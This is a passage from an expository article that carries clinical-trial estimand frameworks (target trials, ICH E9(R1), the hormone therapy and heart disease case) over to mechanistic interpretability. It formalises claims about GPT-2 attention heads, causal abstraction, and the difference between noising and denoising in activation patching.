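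The protocol has to specify who is eligible, the treatment strategies, how patients are assigned to them, the outcome, when follow-up starts and ends, and the causal contrast (the comparison of interest). Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, show that a treatment strategy needs more detail than the name of a drug. Their example is to start semaglutide at a given dose, adjust the dose every three months according to listed clinical factors, and stop or switch if the patient has serious side effects or the drug doesn't work. The alternative is the same strategy with tirzepatide, and the outcome is the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years.

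This detail determines who has followed the strategy. A woman who stops semaglutide because of serious side effects has followed it, since it requires stopping in that case, but a man who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not.

There are then two possible contrasts. The effect of assignment compares what would happen if everyone were assigned to one strategy or the other, whatever they did afterwards. In observational data, a prescription can stand in for assignment. The per-protocol effect makes the same comparison, but supposes that everyone follows the assigned strategy. People often confuse it with the effect among patients who did follow their strategy, who may differ from the rest. One way to estimate the per-protocol effect is to stop counting patients when they depart from their strategy and give more weight to similar patients who stay. If half of the patients with high blood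 pressure depart, each remaining one counts twice.

The choice of when follow-up starts can bias a causal estimate. Suppose researchers define users of a drug as people who took it for a year, but count survival from the first tablet. No user can die in that first year, because anyone who did would not have qualified, so even a useless drug appears to save lives. This is immortal time bias, one of the errors that Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) aim to prevent in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*. In a real trial, researchers would assign treatment and start follow-up on the same day.

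### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy after menopause is one of the best-known cases in which observational studies and a trial conflicted. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, followed 70,533 postmenopausal women in the Nurses' Health Study for up to 20 years and recorded 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. The nurses received questionnaires every two years, and the researchers classified each woman as a current, past or never user of hormones at the start of each two-year period. After adjustment for age, weight, smoking and other risk factors, current users had 0.61 times the never users' risk of these coronary events (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71).

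The Women's Health Initiative then tested a daily tablet of estrogen plus progestin in a randomized trial. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports that 8,506 women aged 50 to 79 (average 63) received the hormones and 8,102 received a placebo. The trial was meant to last 8.5 years, but its monitoring board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 because breast cancer had crossed a preset safety limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Heart disease was also more common among women taking the hormones. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports the final heart results.

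In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data to imitate the trial. They treated the cohort as a sequence of "trials". In each one, they compared eligible women who started estrogen plus progestin with those who didn't, regardless of whether the women later stopped or started treatment.

The table gives the results for estrogen plus progestin. Its ratios compare how often heart disease occurred in the two groups, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common with hormones.

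| Data | Comparison | Period | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, original analysis | Current users and never users | Up to 20 years | 0.64 (0.49–0.85) |
| Trial | Assigned to hormones or placebo | First year | 1.81 (1.09–3.01) |
| Trial | Assigned to hormones or placebo | Whole trial | 1.24 (1.00–1.54) |
| Nurses, re-analysis | Starters and non-starters | First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
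| Nurses, re-analysis | Starters and non-starters | Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |

The original analysis and the trial addressed different questions. A woman deciding whether to take hormones wants to know what happens if she starts, but the original analysis studied current users, who had started and kept going. By Grodstein and colleagues' figures, women with at least five years of use contributed 55% of the current users' follow-up time, and women in their first year contributed only 8%. In the trial, the excess risk was greatest in that first year. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting also left the nurses' analysis, so the long-term users had all gone through the early period without one. Some early heart attacks may also have been counted in the wrong group, because a nurse who began hormones between two questionnaires kept her old status until the next one.

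Changing the question to one about starting hormones removed the apparent protection in the nurses' data, moving the estimate from 0.64 to 0.96 and putting the early ratio above 1, as in the trial. Hernán and colleagues conclude that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining gap between 0.96 and the trial's 1.24. In their re-analysis, the ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. The trial shows a similar pattern, from 0.89 in the first ten years after menopause to 1.71 after twenty, although Manson and colleagues found that this trend could be due to chance. Population and length of follow-up are also parts of the question, so if this explanation is right, even more of the conflict came from comparing answers to different questions.

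It is less secure than the correction for current use. The intervals are wide, and the early ratio of 1.42 is compatible with no effect. The re-analysis also came out six years after the trial's first report, so it showed that the nurses' data can agree with a known answer, which is easier than predicting one. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) provides some separate support. Its trial and observational estimates became rather similar after adjustment for time since starting and for confounding, though some difference remained for stroke. The adjustment for confounding was needed because a well-posed question doesn't make the treated and untreated alike. In a passage that the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, Hernán and co-authors say that copying every other part of a trial can't eliminate the bias that comes from not randomizing.

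The trial's ratio of 1.24 doesn't isolate the effect of continued hormone use, because 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking the study tablets during the trial. When Manson and colleagues stopped counting women six months after they gave up the tablets or began other hormones, the ratio rose to 1.50. They advise caution about this figure, because women who stop may differ from women who continue. The corresponding adjustment in the nurses' re-analysis, which used weights to account for such differences, gave 0.98 over the whole follow-up.

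### The dispute over frameworks

Trial statisticians now have two ways of writing down a causal question, the target trial and the ICH addendum, E9(R1). Hernán and Robins developed the target trial approach, and in a 2026 paper Hernán and colleagues argue that it subsumes the addendum. They object mainly to the order of steps in E9(R1), where researchers list intercurrent events, such as stopping treatment, and then choose a strategy for handling each. But whether stopping is a problem depends on what the patient was supposed to do. If researchers first write down a treatment strategy that allows stopping because of side effects, a patient who stops for that reason has followed it, and the stop needs no separate handling. Similarly, death from other causes interferes with measuring cardiovascular disease, but not if the outcome is "cardiovascular disease or death".

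They also argue that E9(R1) mixes estimands with estimators. The "while on treatment" strategy, which uses outcomes only up to the intercurrent event, specifies which data to keep but not the causal comparison. They accept the treatment policy strategy as the effect of assignment and the composite strategy as a redefined outcome. They object to principal strata because nobody can tell which patients belong to one, so a doctor can't act on the result. They see little use in a hypothetical world without rescue medication, since no doctor would withhold it. E9(R1) also says little about assumptions, so an investigator could choose a hypothetical strategy without realizing that it usually requires adjustment for patients' changing health.

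Drury and colleagues, all four of whom work in the drug industry or have consulted for it, call the two traditions complementary. The addendum's strength is that a doctor or a regulator can read it, because it asks for a few plain-language entries, whereas causal notation packs a lot of information into small symbols. In their example, a trial of oral semaglutide for diabetes, the effect of assignment is E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰], with patients free to stop treatment or take rescue medication as they otherwise would. Adding "d = 0, r = 0" to both superscripts turns it into the effect if nobody stopped treatment or took rescue medication. In the addendum's format, the same change takes a sentence. Drury and colleagues also think that some causal-inference writers pay too much attention to assignment and adherence, when patients may reasonably want to know what the medicine itself does.

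The two papers disagree most directly about "while on treatment". Drury and colleagues write a while-on-treatment effect as a causal estimand, using a trial of arthritis drugs in which 68.8% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug. Let Y¹(t) indicate whether a patient would have a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death by time t if assigned to celecoxib, and let T¹ be 30 days after she would stop taking it, or the end of the trial if that came first. Y⁰ and T⁰ are the same for naproxen. The estimand is E[Y¹(T¹)] − E[Y⁰(T⁰)]. This compares potential outcomes and doesn't depend on any method of analysis, so the criticism that "while on treatment" describes only an estimator is too strong.

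But a precisely defined quantity can still be a poor choice. If celecoxib made patients so sick that they stopped taking it within a week, they would have little time to have a heart attack while on it, and the drug would look safe. Drury and colleagues acknowledge that the estimand is hard to interpret when patients stop one drug sooner than the other, and suggest counting events relative to time on treatment instead.

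The two sides are closer on much of the rest than their titles suggest. Hernán and colleagues concede that the frameworks can define identical estimands with the parts in a different order. Writing out the full treatment strategy first seems better, because it settles many intercurrent events before anyone has to classify them. The addendum remains a useful checklist for a team whose members don't all read causal notation, and Drury and colleagues' formulas can show where its wording is vague.

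### What carries over to a network

Most of the conditions that trouble epidemiologists are easy to meet in a network, though this is again only an analogy. A researcher can run every prompt both with and without the intervention, so each prompt serves as its own control and there is no need to assume that two groups are exchangeable. Confounding by indication mostly disappears, and prompts don't drop out of the study. Positivity holds in that the researcher can impose any value on any prompt, though the network might never produce that value on its own.

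Confounding becomes a problem again when researchers only observe the model without intervening. Suppose they find that head 9.9 attends more strongly to the right name on prompts that the model answers correctly. Some names may be easier for the whole model to handle, which could raise both the attention and the accuracy even if the head contributed nothing. Selection bias can also return if researchers drop prompts because of what happened after the intervention, which is like analysing only the patients who kept taking their tablets. Restricting the study to prompts that the intact model gets right is a legitimate eligibility rule if the researchers state it.

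Consistency applies fully to interpretability, as does the need to specify the population, the outcome and the contrast. The treatment strategy needs the most care. In the semaglutide trial, researchers had to decide whether to estimate the drug's effect with rescue medication allowed or the effect if patients hadn't taken any. Similarly, after ablating head 9.9, an experimenter can let the later heads respond or hold them at their values from the intact run, and the same ablation measures a different effect in each case.

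## Writing "this component implements X" as an estimand

The sentence "head 9.9 implements name copying" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own experiment. To write these down, let x be a clean prompt, such as the Mary-and-John sentence, and let h(x) be the head's output on it. Y(x) is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". Y(x; h ← v) is the logit difference on the same prompt when an experimenter replaces the head's output with v and lets the rest of the network run. E is the average over a stated distribution of prompts.

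### Five claims behind one verb

| Claim | Quantity |
|---|---|
| An outside classifier can read X from the component | The best accuracy that a classifier of a stated kind reaches when it predicts X from h(x) |
| Changing the component changes the behaviour | E[Y(x) − Y(x; h ← v)] |
| The behaviour fails without the component | Among prompts with Y(x) > 0, the share with Y(x; h ← v) ≤ 0 |
| The component is enough on its own | E[Y(x; all other components ← v)] ÷ E[Y(x)] |
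| The component carries a variable of a stated algorithm | The share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer |

Joshi and colleagues give formulas close to the first three. Researchers usually test the first claim with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a component's output. A successful probe shows that the output contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues cite two results that make this a practical concern. Probes can reach high accuracy on randomly assigned labels, so some of their success is memorization. And how easily a probe can read a property does not correlate with how much the model's performance depends on it.

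The second and third claims are easy to confuse because researchers test both by removing something. Head 9.9 is an example of how they differ. Removing it lowers the logit difference by about 0.3 on average, while the usual difference on this task is above 3. So the head has an effect, but the model would probably give most of the same answers without it.

"Enough on its own" is itself ambiguous. The formula in the table keeps one component and ablates the others, which is the faithfulness test applied to a one-component circuit. Denoising is a weaker test, since the component only has to restore some of the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" in a still weaker sense, for an intervention that shifts the model's average output. In that sense, almost any head with a measurable effect is sufficient.

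Philosophers have had a similar problem with the word "represents". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three criteria from Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if removing that information hurts the model's performance, and if the activations can misrepresent. The last criterion is met when patching in activations from an input that has the property makes the model more likely to treat another input as having it. To test this for head 9.9, one would take its output from a sentence where the right answer is "Nora", patch it into the Mary-and-John sentence, and check whether the model becomes more likely to answer "Nora".

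Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the model's as well. The fifth claim in the table is about intermediate steps, and it takes more to specify than the others.

### Carrying a variable of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a task about two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (A) and whether the second pair matches (B), then checks whether A equals B.

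Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to solve this task. They then stated an alignment, which says what part of the network corresponds to each variable of the algorithm. The first four neurons of the first hidden layer correspond to A and the other four to B. The test of B goes like this:

1. Choose a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
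2. Choose a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Now only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false".
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give B the value it has on the source input. A and B are now both true, so the algorithm's answer is "true".
4. Run the network on the base input, but give the four neurons for B the values they had on the source input. Check whether the network's answer is also "true".

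The example is useful because neither input produces "true" by itself. The swap in step 4 is called an interchange intervention, and mechanically it is ordinary activation patching. Causal abstraction adds step 3, a prediction of exactly what the patched network should output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Three shapes in four places give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping B, and 531,441 combinations for swapping A and B from separate sources. The hand-built network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that the exact relation rarely holds in practice for trained networks, and uses the accuracy as a graded version of it.

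The accuracy is an average over a distribution of swaps, so the estimand has to include that distribution. Suppose a network solves the shapes task perfectly, but the four neurons a researcher has aligned with B do nothing. If the shapes are random, a pair matches one time in three, so the base and source inputs have the same value of B in 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9 of cases. In those cases the swap shouldn't change the answer, and it doesn't, so the useless neurons score 56%. They would score zero if the researcher sampled only base and source inputs that differ in B. Geiger and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between the network's and the algorithm's answers.

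In the IOI task, the natural variable for a name mover is the name that remains after the algorithm drops the repeated one. The test would put head 9.9's output from a sentence whose remaining name is "Nora" into the Mary-and-John run and check whether the model answers "Nora". It probably wouldn't, since heads 9.6 and 10.0 would still be writing "Mary". Head 9.9 could therefore pass Ayonrinde and Jaburi's misrepresentation criterion, by making "Nora" more likely, and still fail to carry the algorithm's variable. All three name movers together are a better candidate for carrying it.

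### How flexible the alignment may be

A network may not store a variable in a separate group of neurons. *Finding Alignments* therefore proposes distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation of the hidden layer's activations that would put the variable in a few coordinates. The experimenter swaps those coordinates between two inputs, then reverses the rotation so the network receives activations in their usual form. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. For a network trained on the shapes task, this method finds a rotation with a perfect match, even though the algorithm isn't apparent from the weights.

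A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without that restriction, one can map any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One of these is that different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers. A flexible enough map can then give each pattern of activations the value the algorithm's variable would have for the input that produced it.

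Their experiments show that the problem also arises in practice. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, which suggests that much of the information is in how simple the map can be.

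Geiger and colleagues nevertheless don't want to build linearity into the theory. They cite small recurrent networks that store information in a form no linear map can separate, and say that experiments should determine whether a given way of dividing up a network is useful. This is a reasonable warning against assuming linearity everywhere. But Sutter and colleagues' result means that with unrestricted maps the experiment can't fail, so it can't test whether the division is useful. A claim that a component carries a variable therefore has to include the kind of map allowed. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the map.

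### The quantity asked for and the quantity identified

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand, the intervention class and the equivalence class for an interpretability claim. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that the claim is about, such as patching activations, adding a direction or editing weights. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare these hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same to anyone without a magnet. An estimand is identified if it has the same value for every hypothesis that fits the evidence.

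They sort questions by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
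| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

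The quantity a claim describes and the quantity the method identifies can be on different rungs. For example, researchers may train a probe and write that the layer "encodes" refusal, which can be read as a claim on a higher rung than the probe supports. Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of the published claims they coded could be read in this stronger way. The two quantities can also differ on the same rung, as when researchers patch head 9.6 and call it "the IOI mechanism" without comparing it with other sets of components.

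Their treatment of necessity is less convincing. They place "without this component, the output would have been different" on the counterfactual rung, and say that patching can't establish it without a structural model. Pearl's method for counterfactuals is to infer the unobserved background factors behind what happened, make the change, and then work out the result with those factors held fixed. The first step is very hard when the subject is a patient, but a network with a fixed prompt and no random sampling has no unobserved factors to infer. Running the Mary-and-John prompt again with head 9.9's output replaced therefore gives the counterfactual answer for that prompt.

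The demand makes more sense when the claim leaves open what to hold fixed, such as whether later heads may respond, or when it concerns a concept such as honesty, which an experimenter can't set directly like a head's output. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in networks of this type.

Lin and Liu propose a related norm, under which researchers would state in their papers whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. This norm covers the step from evidence to estimand but gives less help with wording the estimand, which the clinical trial framework treats in most detail.

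### Five attributes for a network

The ICH addendum's five attributes can be adapted by analogy to a component of a network, though neither the ICH nor Joshi and colleagues propose this. The right-hand column gives one possible version for head 9.9.

| Attribute | What researchers specify | Head 9.9 on the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Model and checkpoint, prompt distribution, token position, exclusions | GPT-2 small as released; prompts from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates; the last token; no exclusions |
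| Treatment | Component, replacement and comparator | The head's output, replaced with its output on a matching three-name prompt; compared with an untouched run |
| Variable | The outcome for each prompt | Logit of the right name minus logit of the repeated name |
| Intercurrent events | What may happen downstream, and how to handle it | Later components may respond; their response counts as part of the effect |
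| Summary measure | How to combine the prompts | Mean difference |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at some stage of training. Researchers need to name it because a head may acquire its role late in training or lose it with further training. They need to specify the prompt distribution just as carefully. Wang and colleagues filled their templates with random single-token names, so a claim about their distribution doesn't cover names with more than one token.

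Whether to exclude prompts that the model gets wrong depends on what "wrong" means. Wang and colleagues count hardly any such prompts, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* counts about one in five. A stricter criterion for success could produce such a difference, for instance if the right name had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Under the stricter criterion, "prompts the model gets right" is a noticeably different population, presumably with fewer sentences on which the model is nearly undecided.

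The treatment must specify what an experimenter replaces in "head 9.9". Mueller and colleagues complain that papers in this field often don't define the basic causal units of the mechanisms they discuss. Here the unit is the vector the head adds to the residual stream at the last token. The replacement comes from a three-name prompt with the same template, place and object.

Intercurrent events are the hardest attribute to carry over, because a network has no patients who make decisions. But some events after the replacement still change what the outcome means. Backup name movers may take over the copying, and the negative name movers may suppress the name less. The network also rescales the residual stream just before computing the logits, so removing one head's contribution can change the weight of all the others. The version in the table handles these events as a treatment policy strategy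 would, by letting them happen and including their effects in the outcome.

### The estimand for head 9.9

In words, the estimand is the average drop in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated name, compared with an untouched run, when we replace head 9.9's output at the last token with its value on a matching three-name prompt and let all later components recompute their outputs. The model is GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it, and the average is over prompts from Wang and colleagues' IOI distribution, including those the model gets wrong.

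In symbols:

τ = E[Y(x) − Y(x; h ← h(x′))]

Here x is an IOI prompt, x′ is its three-name counterpart, and h is the output of head 9.9 at the last token. The average is over pairs (x, x′) generated by drawing a template, a place, an object and the names at random from finite lists. With enough computing time, one could therefore run every pair and calculate τ exactly.

In Geiger and colleagues' terms, τ is an indirect effect with the sign reversed. Changing the whole prompt from x to x′ would alter the logit difference through many paths. The indirect effect is the change when only head 9.9 takes the value it has on x′.

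Written out like this, τ turns out to be a poor translation of "implements name copying". It measures how much the model's preference for the right name depends on the head, and a head could score well by suppressing "John" without ever copying "Mary". A second estimand is closer to copying. Let s be another IOI prompt, such as "When Nora and Gary went to the store, Gary gave a drink to", and let N(x) be the logit for "Nora" minus the logit for "Gary" when the model runs on the Mary-and-John prompt. Then

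κ = E[N(x; h ← h(s)) − N(x)]

is the average amount by which the head's output from one sentence carries that sentence's remaining name into another. It is positive if the head copies. Someone who wants to claim that head 9.9 implements name copying for this task should probably report both, because τ is about whether the model relies on the head and κ is about what the head contributes. Wang and colleagues' copy score also concerns what the head contributes, but they calculate it as if the head attended perfectly to a name, whereas κ uses the attention the head actually had on s.

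### Changing one attribute at a time

Each row below starts from τ and changes a single entry.

| Attribute | Change | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Only prompts that the intact model gets right | How much does the head contribute when the model succeeds? |
| Population | Ordinary web sentences with two names | Does the head matter outside the 15 templates? |
| Treatment | Replace the output with zero | What if the head wrote nothing, including the constant part that later components may rely on? |
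| Treatment | Take x′ from the same sentence with Mary and John in the other order | Does the head write anything that depends on where the right name stood? |
| Treatment | Put the clean output into the three-name run | How much of the preference for "Mary" can the head restore? |
| Variable | Probability of the right name | How much likelier does the head make the right name, against all other tokens? |
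| Intercurrent events | Hold later heads at their values from the untouched run | How much does the head contribute if no other head reacts? |
| Summary measure | Share of prompts on which the answer flips | How often does the right answer depend on the head? |

Some of these changes already have names. Holding the later heads fixed gives essentially the direct effect on the output that Wang and colleagues measured with a method they call path patching. In clinical-trial terms, this resembles a hypothetical strategy, because it concerns a situation that wouldn't arise if one simply removed the head. Putting the clean output into the three-name run is called denoising.

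A mean effect can hide whether removing a component changes the model's answers. Suppose, in an invented example, that the intact model has a logit difference of exactly 2 on each of 100 prompts. If removing one head lowers the difference by 0.3 on every prompt, the mean effect is 0.3 and no answer changes. If removing another head lowers it by 3 on ten prompts and has no effect on the rest, the mean effect is also 0.3, but the model gets those ten answers wrong. Only the second head is necessary for correct answers, and only on those ten prompts. It would be worth finding out what they have in common.

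Ratios cause a different problem, because a researcher can divide the effect by the original logit difference for each prompt or once, after averaging. If a prompt's logit difference starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.3, its ratio is 300%, and a few such prompts can dominate an average of ratios. Dividing the average fall by the average starting value avoids this, but gives more weight to prompts with large logit differences. Neither is wrong, but they are different estimands, and "the head accounts for 30% of the effect" could describe either.

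### A learned feature

The template also works for components that researchers find by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. This smaller network learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by the texts that activate it. A typical claim is that a feature represents refusal.

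The population for this claim would be a named model and a set of harmful requests. The treatment sets the feature to zero in one layer, at every token, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The comparator is an untouched run, the variable is whether the model refuses, as judged by a stated rule, and the summary is the difference in refusal rates. Other features may supply the same information downstream, or the model may produce nonsense, which is neither refusal nor compliance, and researchers have to decide in advance how to count it.

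The definition of the treatment also has to specify the autoencoder. Joshi and colleagues explain that autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, and that many different dictionaries can do this about equally well. "The refusal feature" is therefore a direction in one particular dictionary. If a researcher means that the model itself has such a feature, the estimand should cover multiple dictionaries. For example, it could be the average effect across ten separately trained dictionaries, using the feature in each that best predicts refusal.

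The label can also be ambiguous. If the honest texts in a dataset also happen to be the formal ones, a feature that separates them from the rest fits "honesty" and "formality" equally well. Joshi and colleagues suggest always reporting the comparison texts along with the label, and testing the feature on other datasets where some texts have only one of the two properties.

### A steering vector

Steering means adding a fixed direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations to push the model toward some behaviour, such as refusal. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful experiment identifies that the model's outputs vary with α. Researchers often go on to claim that the model has an internal refusal variable and that v is that variable.

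How strongly v can cause refusal and how much the model relies on v to refuse are different estimands. The first is the rise in the refusal rate on harmless requests from adding αv in a given layer. The second is the fall in the refusal rate on harmful requests from removing the part of the activations that lies along v. Suppose the first is 75 percentage points and the second is 2 (both figures are invented). Then adding v effectively makes the model refuse, but the model hardly relies on v when it refuses without steering. The first estimand also depends on the comparator. Comparing αv with no steering measures the total effect of adding it, while comparing it with a random vector of the same length shows how much of that effect comes from the direction and how much from disturbing the network at all.

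### Which methods remain

Writing down the estimand rules out some methods before anyone runs an experiment. For example, a probe of a head's output can't show that the head is necessary, however accurate the probe is. Two networks could be identical up to and including head 9.9, with later layers using the head's output only in the first. Any probe of that output would have the same accuracy in both networks, but removing the head would make a difference only in the first. In Joshi and colleagues' vocabulary, the two networks belong to the same equivalence class until someone intervenes.

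The same reasoning applies to Wang and colleagues' copy score and to the head's attention pattern. Both would be the same in the two networks, no matter how clearly the attention pattern picks out the right name.

Interventions also have limits. Denoising tests sufficiency, so it can't settle a necessity claim either. A faithfulness score for the 26-head circuit doesn't isolate one head's contribution. A gradient-based method measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a component, so it estimates τ well only if the response stays roughly proportional to the change all the way to the replacement value.

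The remaining ways to estimate τ are to run the replacement on a sample of prompts, or to use an approximation that takes less compute and check it against some of those runs. Researchers can use the same runs for the necessity claim, but they must count the prompts on which the answer flips. A team that has only a probe can still make the first claim in the list, that a classifier of a stated kind can predict the name from the head's output.

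## Mathematical results on what activation patching measures

Head 9.9 scores 2.575 under denoising and 0.294 under noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the difference between two such scores is a distinct quantity that epidemiologists had already defined for patients. Other mathematical results concern inferring "the circuit" or "the algorithm" from scores, where several incompatible circuits or algorithms can pass the same test.

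### Direct and indirect effects

COVID-19 vaccination can, in rare cases, cause inflammation of the heart, but it also helps prevent infection, which can cause the same inflammation. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) uses this as an example of a treatment that acts by more than one route. The indirect effect is the part of the vaccine's effect on heart inflammation that passes through infection, the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest.

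The indirect effect for one woman is defined using a hybrid state in which her infection status is what it would be with the vaccine, but everything else about her is as it would be without it. Nobody can observe her in this state. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a randomized crossover trial, where each patient gets both treatments in turn, can't separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

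One can also define the indirect effect the other way round, by changing the infection status of a vaccinated woman. The two definitions agree if infection adds the same risk with or without the vaccine, but generally differ otherwise.

In a network, the prompt takes the place of the vaccine and a component's output takes the place of infection. As before, x is the Mary-and-John prompt, x′ the Gary-and-Nora prompt, h the output of head 9.9 and Y the "Mary" minus "John" logit difference, whichever prompt the model is processing. For this pair of prompts, the total effect (TE), the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE) are:

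TE = Y(x) − Y(x′)

NIE = Y(x) − Y(x; h ← h(x′))

PIE = Y(x′; h ← h(x)) − Y(x′)

The NIE is what noising measures, and its average over prompt pairs is the estimand τ. The PIE is what denoising measures.

Other authors use these names differently. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland wrote of a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect", and Pearl later replaced these names with "natural" effects. But *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the natural indirect effect with the exposure kept at its baseline value, so that effect corresponds to the PIE here if the counterfactual prompt is the baseline. The sign also varies between papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) subtracts the clean run from the patched run, so a head that helps the model gets a negative score.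 Here, a positive effect always means that the head's clean output favours the right name.

### Why noising and denoising differ

The proof needs only subtraction. The later layers work from what the head writes, h, and from everything else in the residual stream, r. Let Φ(r, h) be the logit difference that results, and let r′ and h′ be the values from the counterfactual prompt. Then

PIE = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′)

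NIE = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′)

Both formulas compare h with h′, but in different surroundings. Subtracting the PIE from the NIE gives the interaction effect:

INT = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′) − Φ(r′, h) + Φ(r′, h′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction is positive if the head's clean output promotes the right name more when the rest of the model is also processing the clean prompt, and negative if it promotes it less. The total effect is the sum of the PIE, the interaction and a pure direct effect, Φ(r, h′) − Φ(r′, h′), which is the change when everything except the head switches to the clean prompt.

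The difference can be large, as in a toy model with two heads, A and B. Each head writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and a later component combines their outputs. The table shows the results of intervening on head A.

| | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noising run (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising run (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
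| Counterfactual run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIE, from noising | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PIE, from denoising | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain this asymmetry between noising and denoising. The interaction between the heads gives the asymmetry's size and sign. The two methods agree only when the later component adds the heads' outputs.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie that works like AND. A drug activates a protein, and the two then attack a disease together, but neither works without the other. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are therefore both zero, though the total effect is not. Stopping the protein from activating in a treated patient would remove the whole benefit, so the indirect effect in the noising sense equals the total effect.

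### When the interaction vanishes

If the head were the only route from the prompt to the answer, r and r′ would be equal and there would be no interaction. But transformers always have a route around the head, because every head and MLP adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Information can also pass through the other eleven heads in the same layer.

A bypass doesn't guarantee an interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that

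INT = δₕᵀ H̄ δᵣ

where δₕ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δᵣ is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation. Curvature here means how much the effect of changing one input depends on the value of another. For example, suppose the later layers multiply two numbers, one from the head and one from the bypass. If the head's number goes from 0 to 2 and the bypass's from 0 to 3, the result is 6 when both change and 0 when only one does, so the interaction is 6. Halving both changes reduces it to 1.5.

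The interaction is therefore zero if the head's output is the same on both prompts, if the bypass is the same, or if the later layers simply add the two contributions. It also tends to be small when the prompts are very similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE and computing the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

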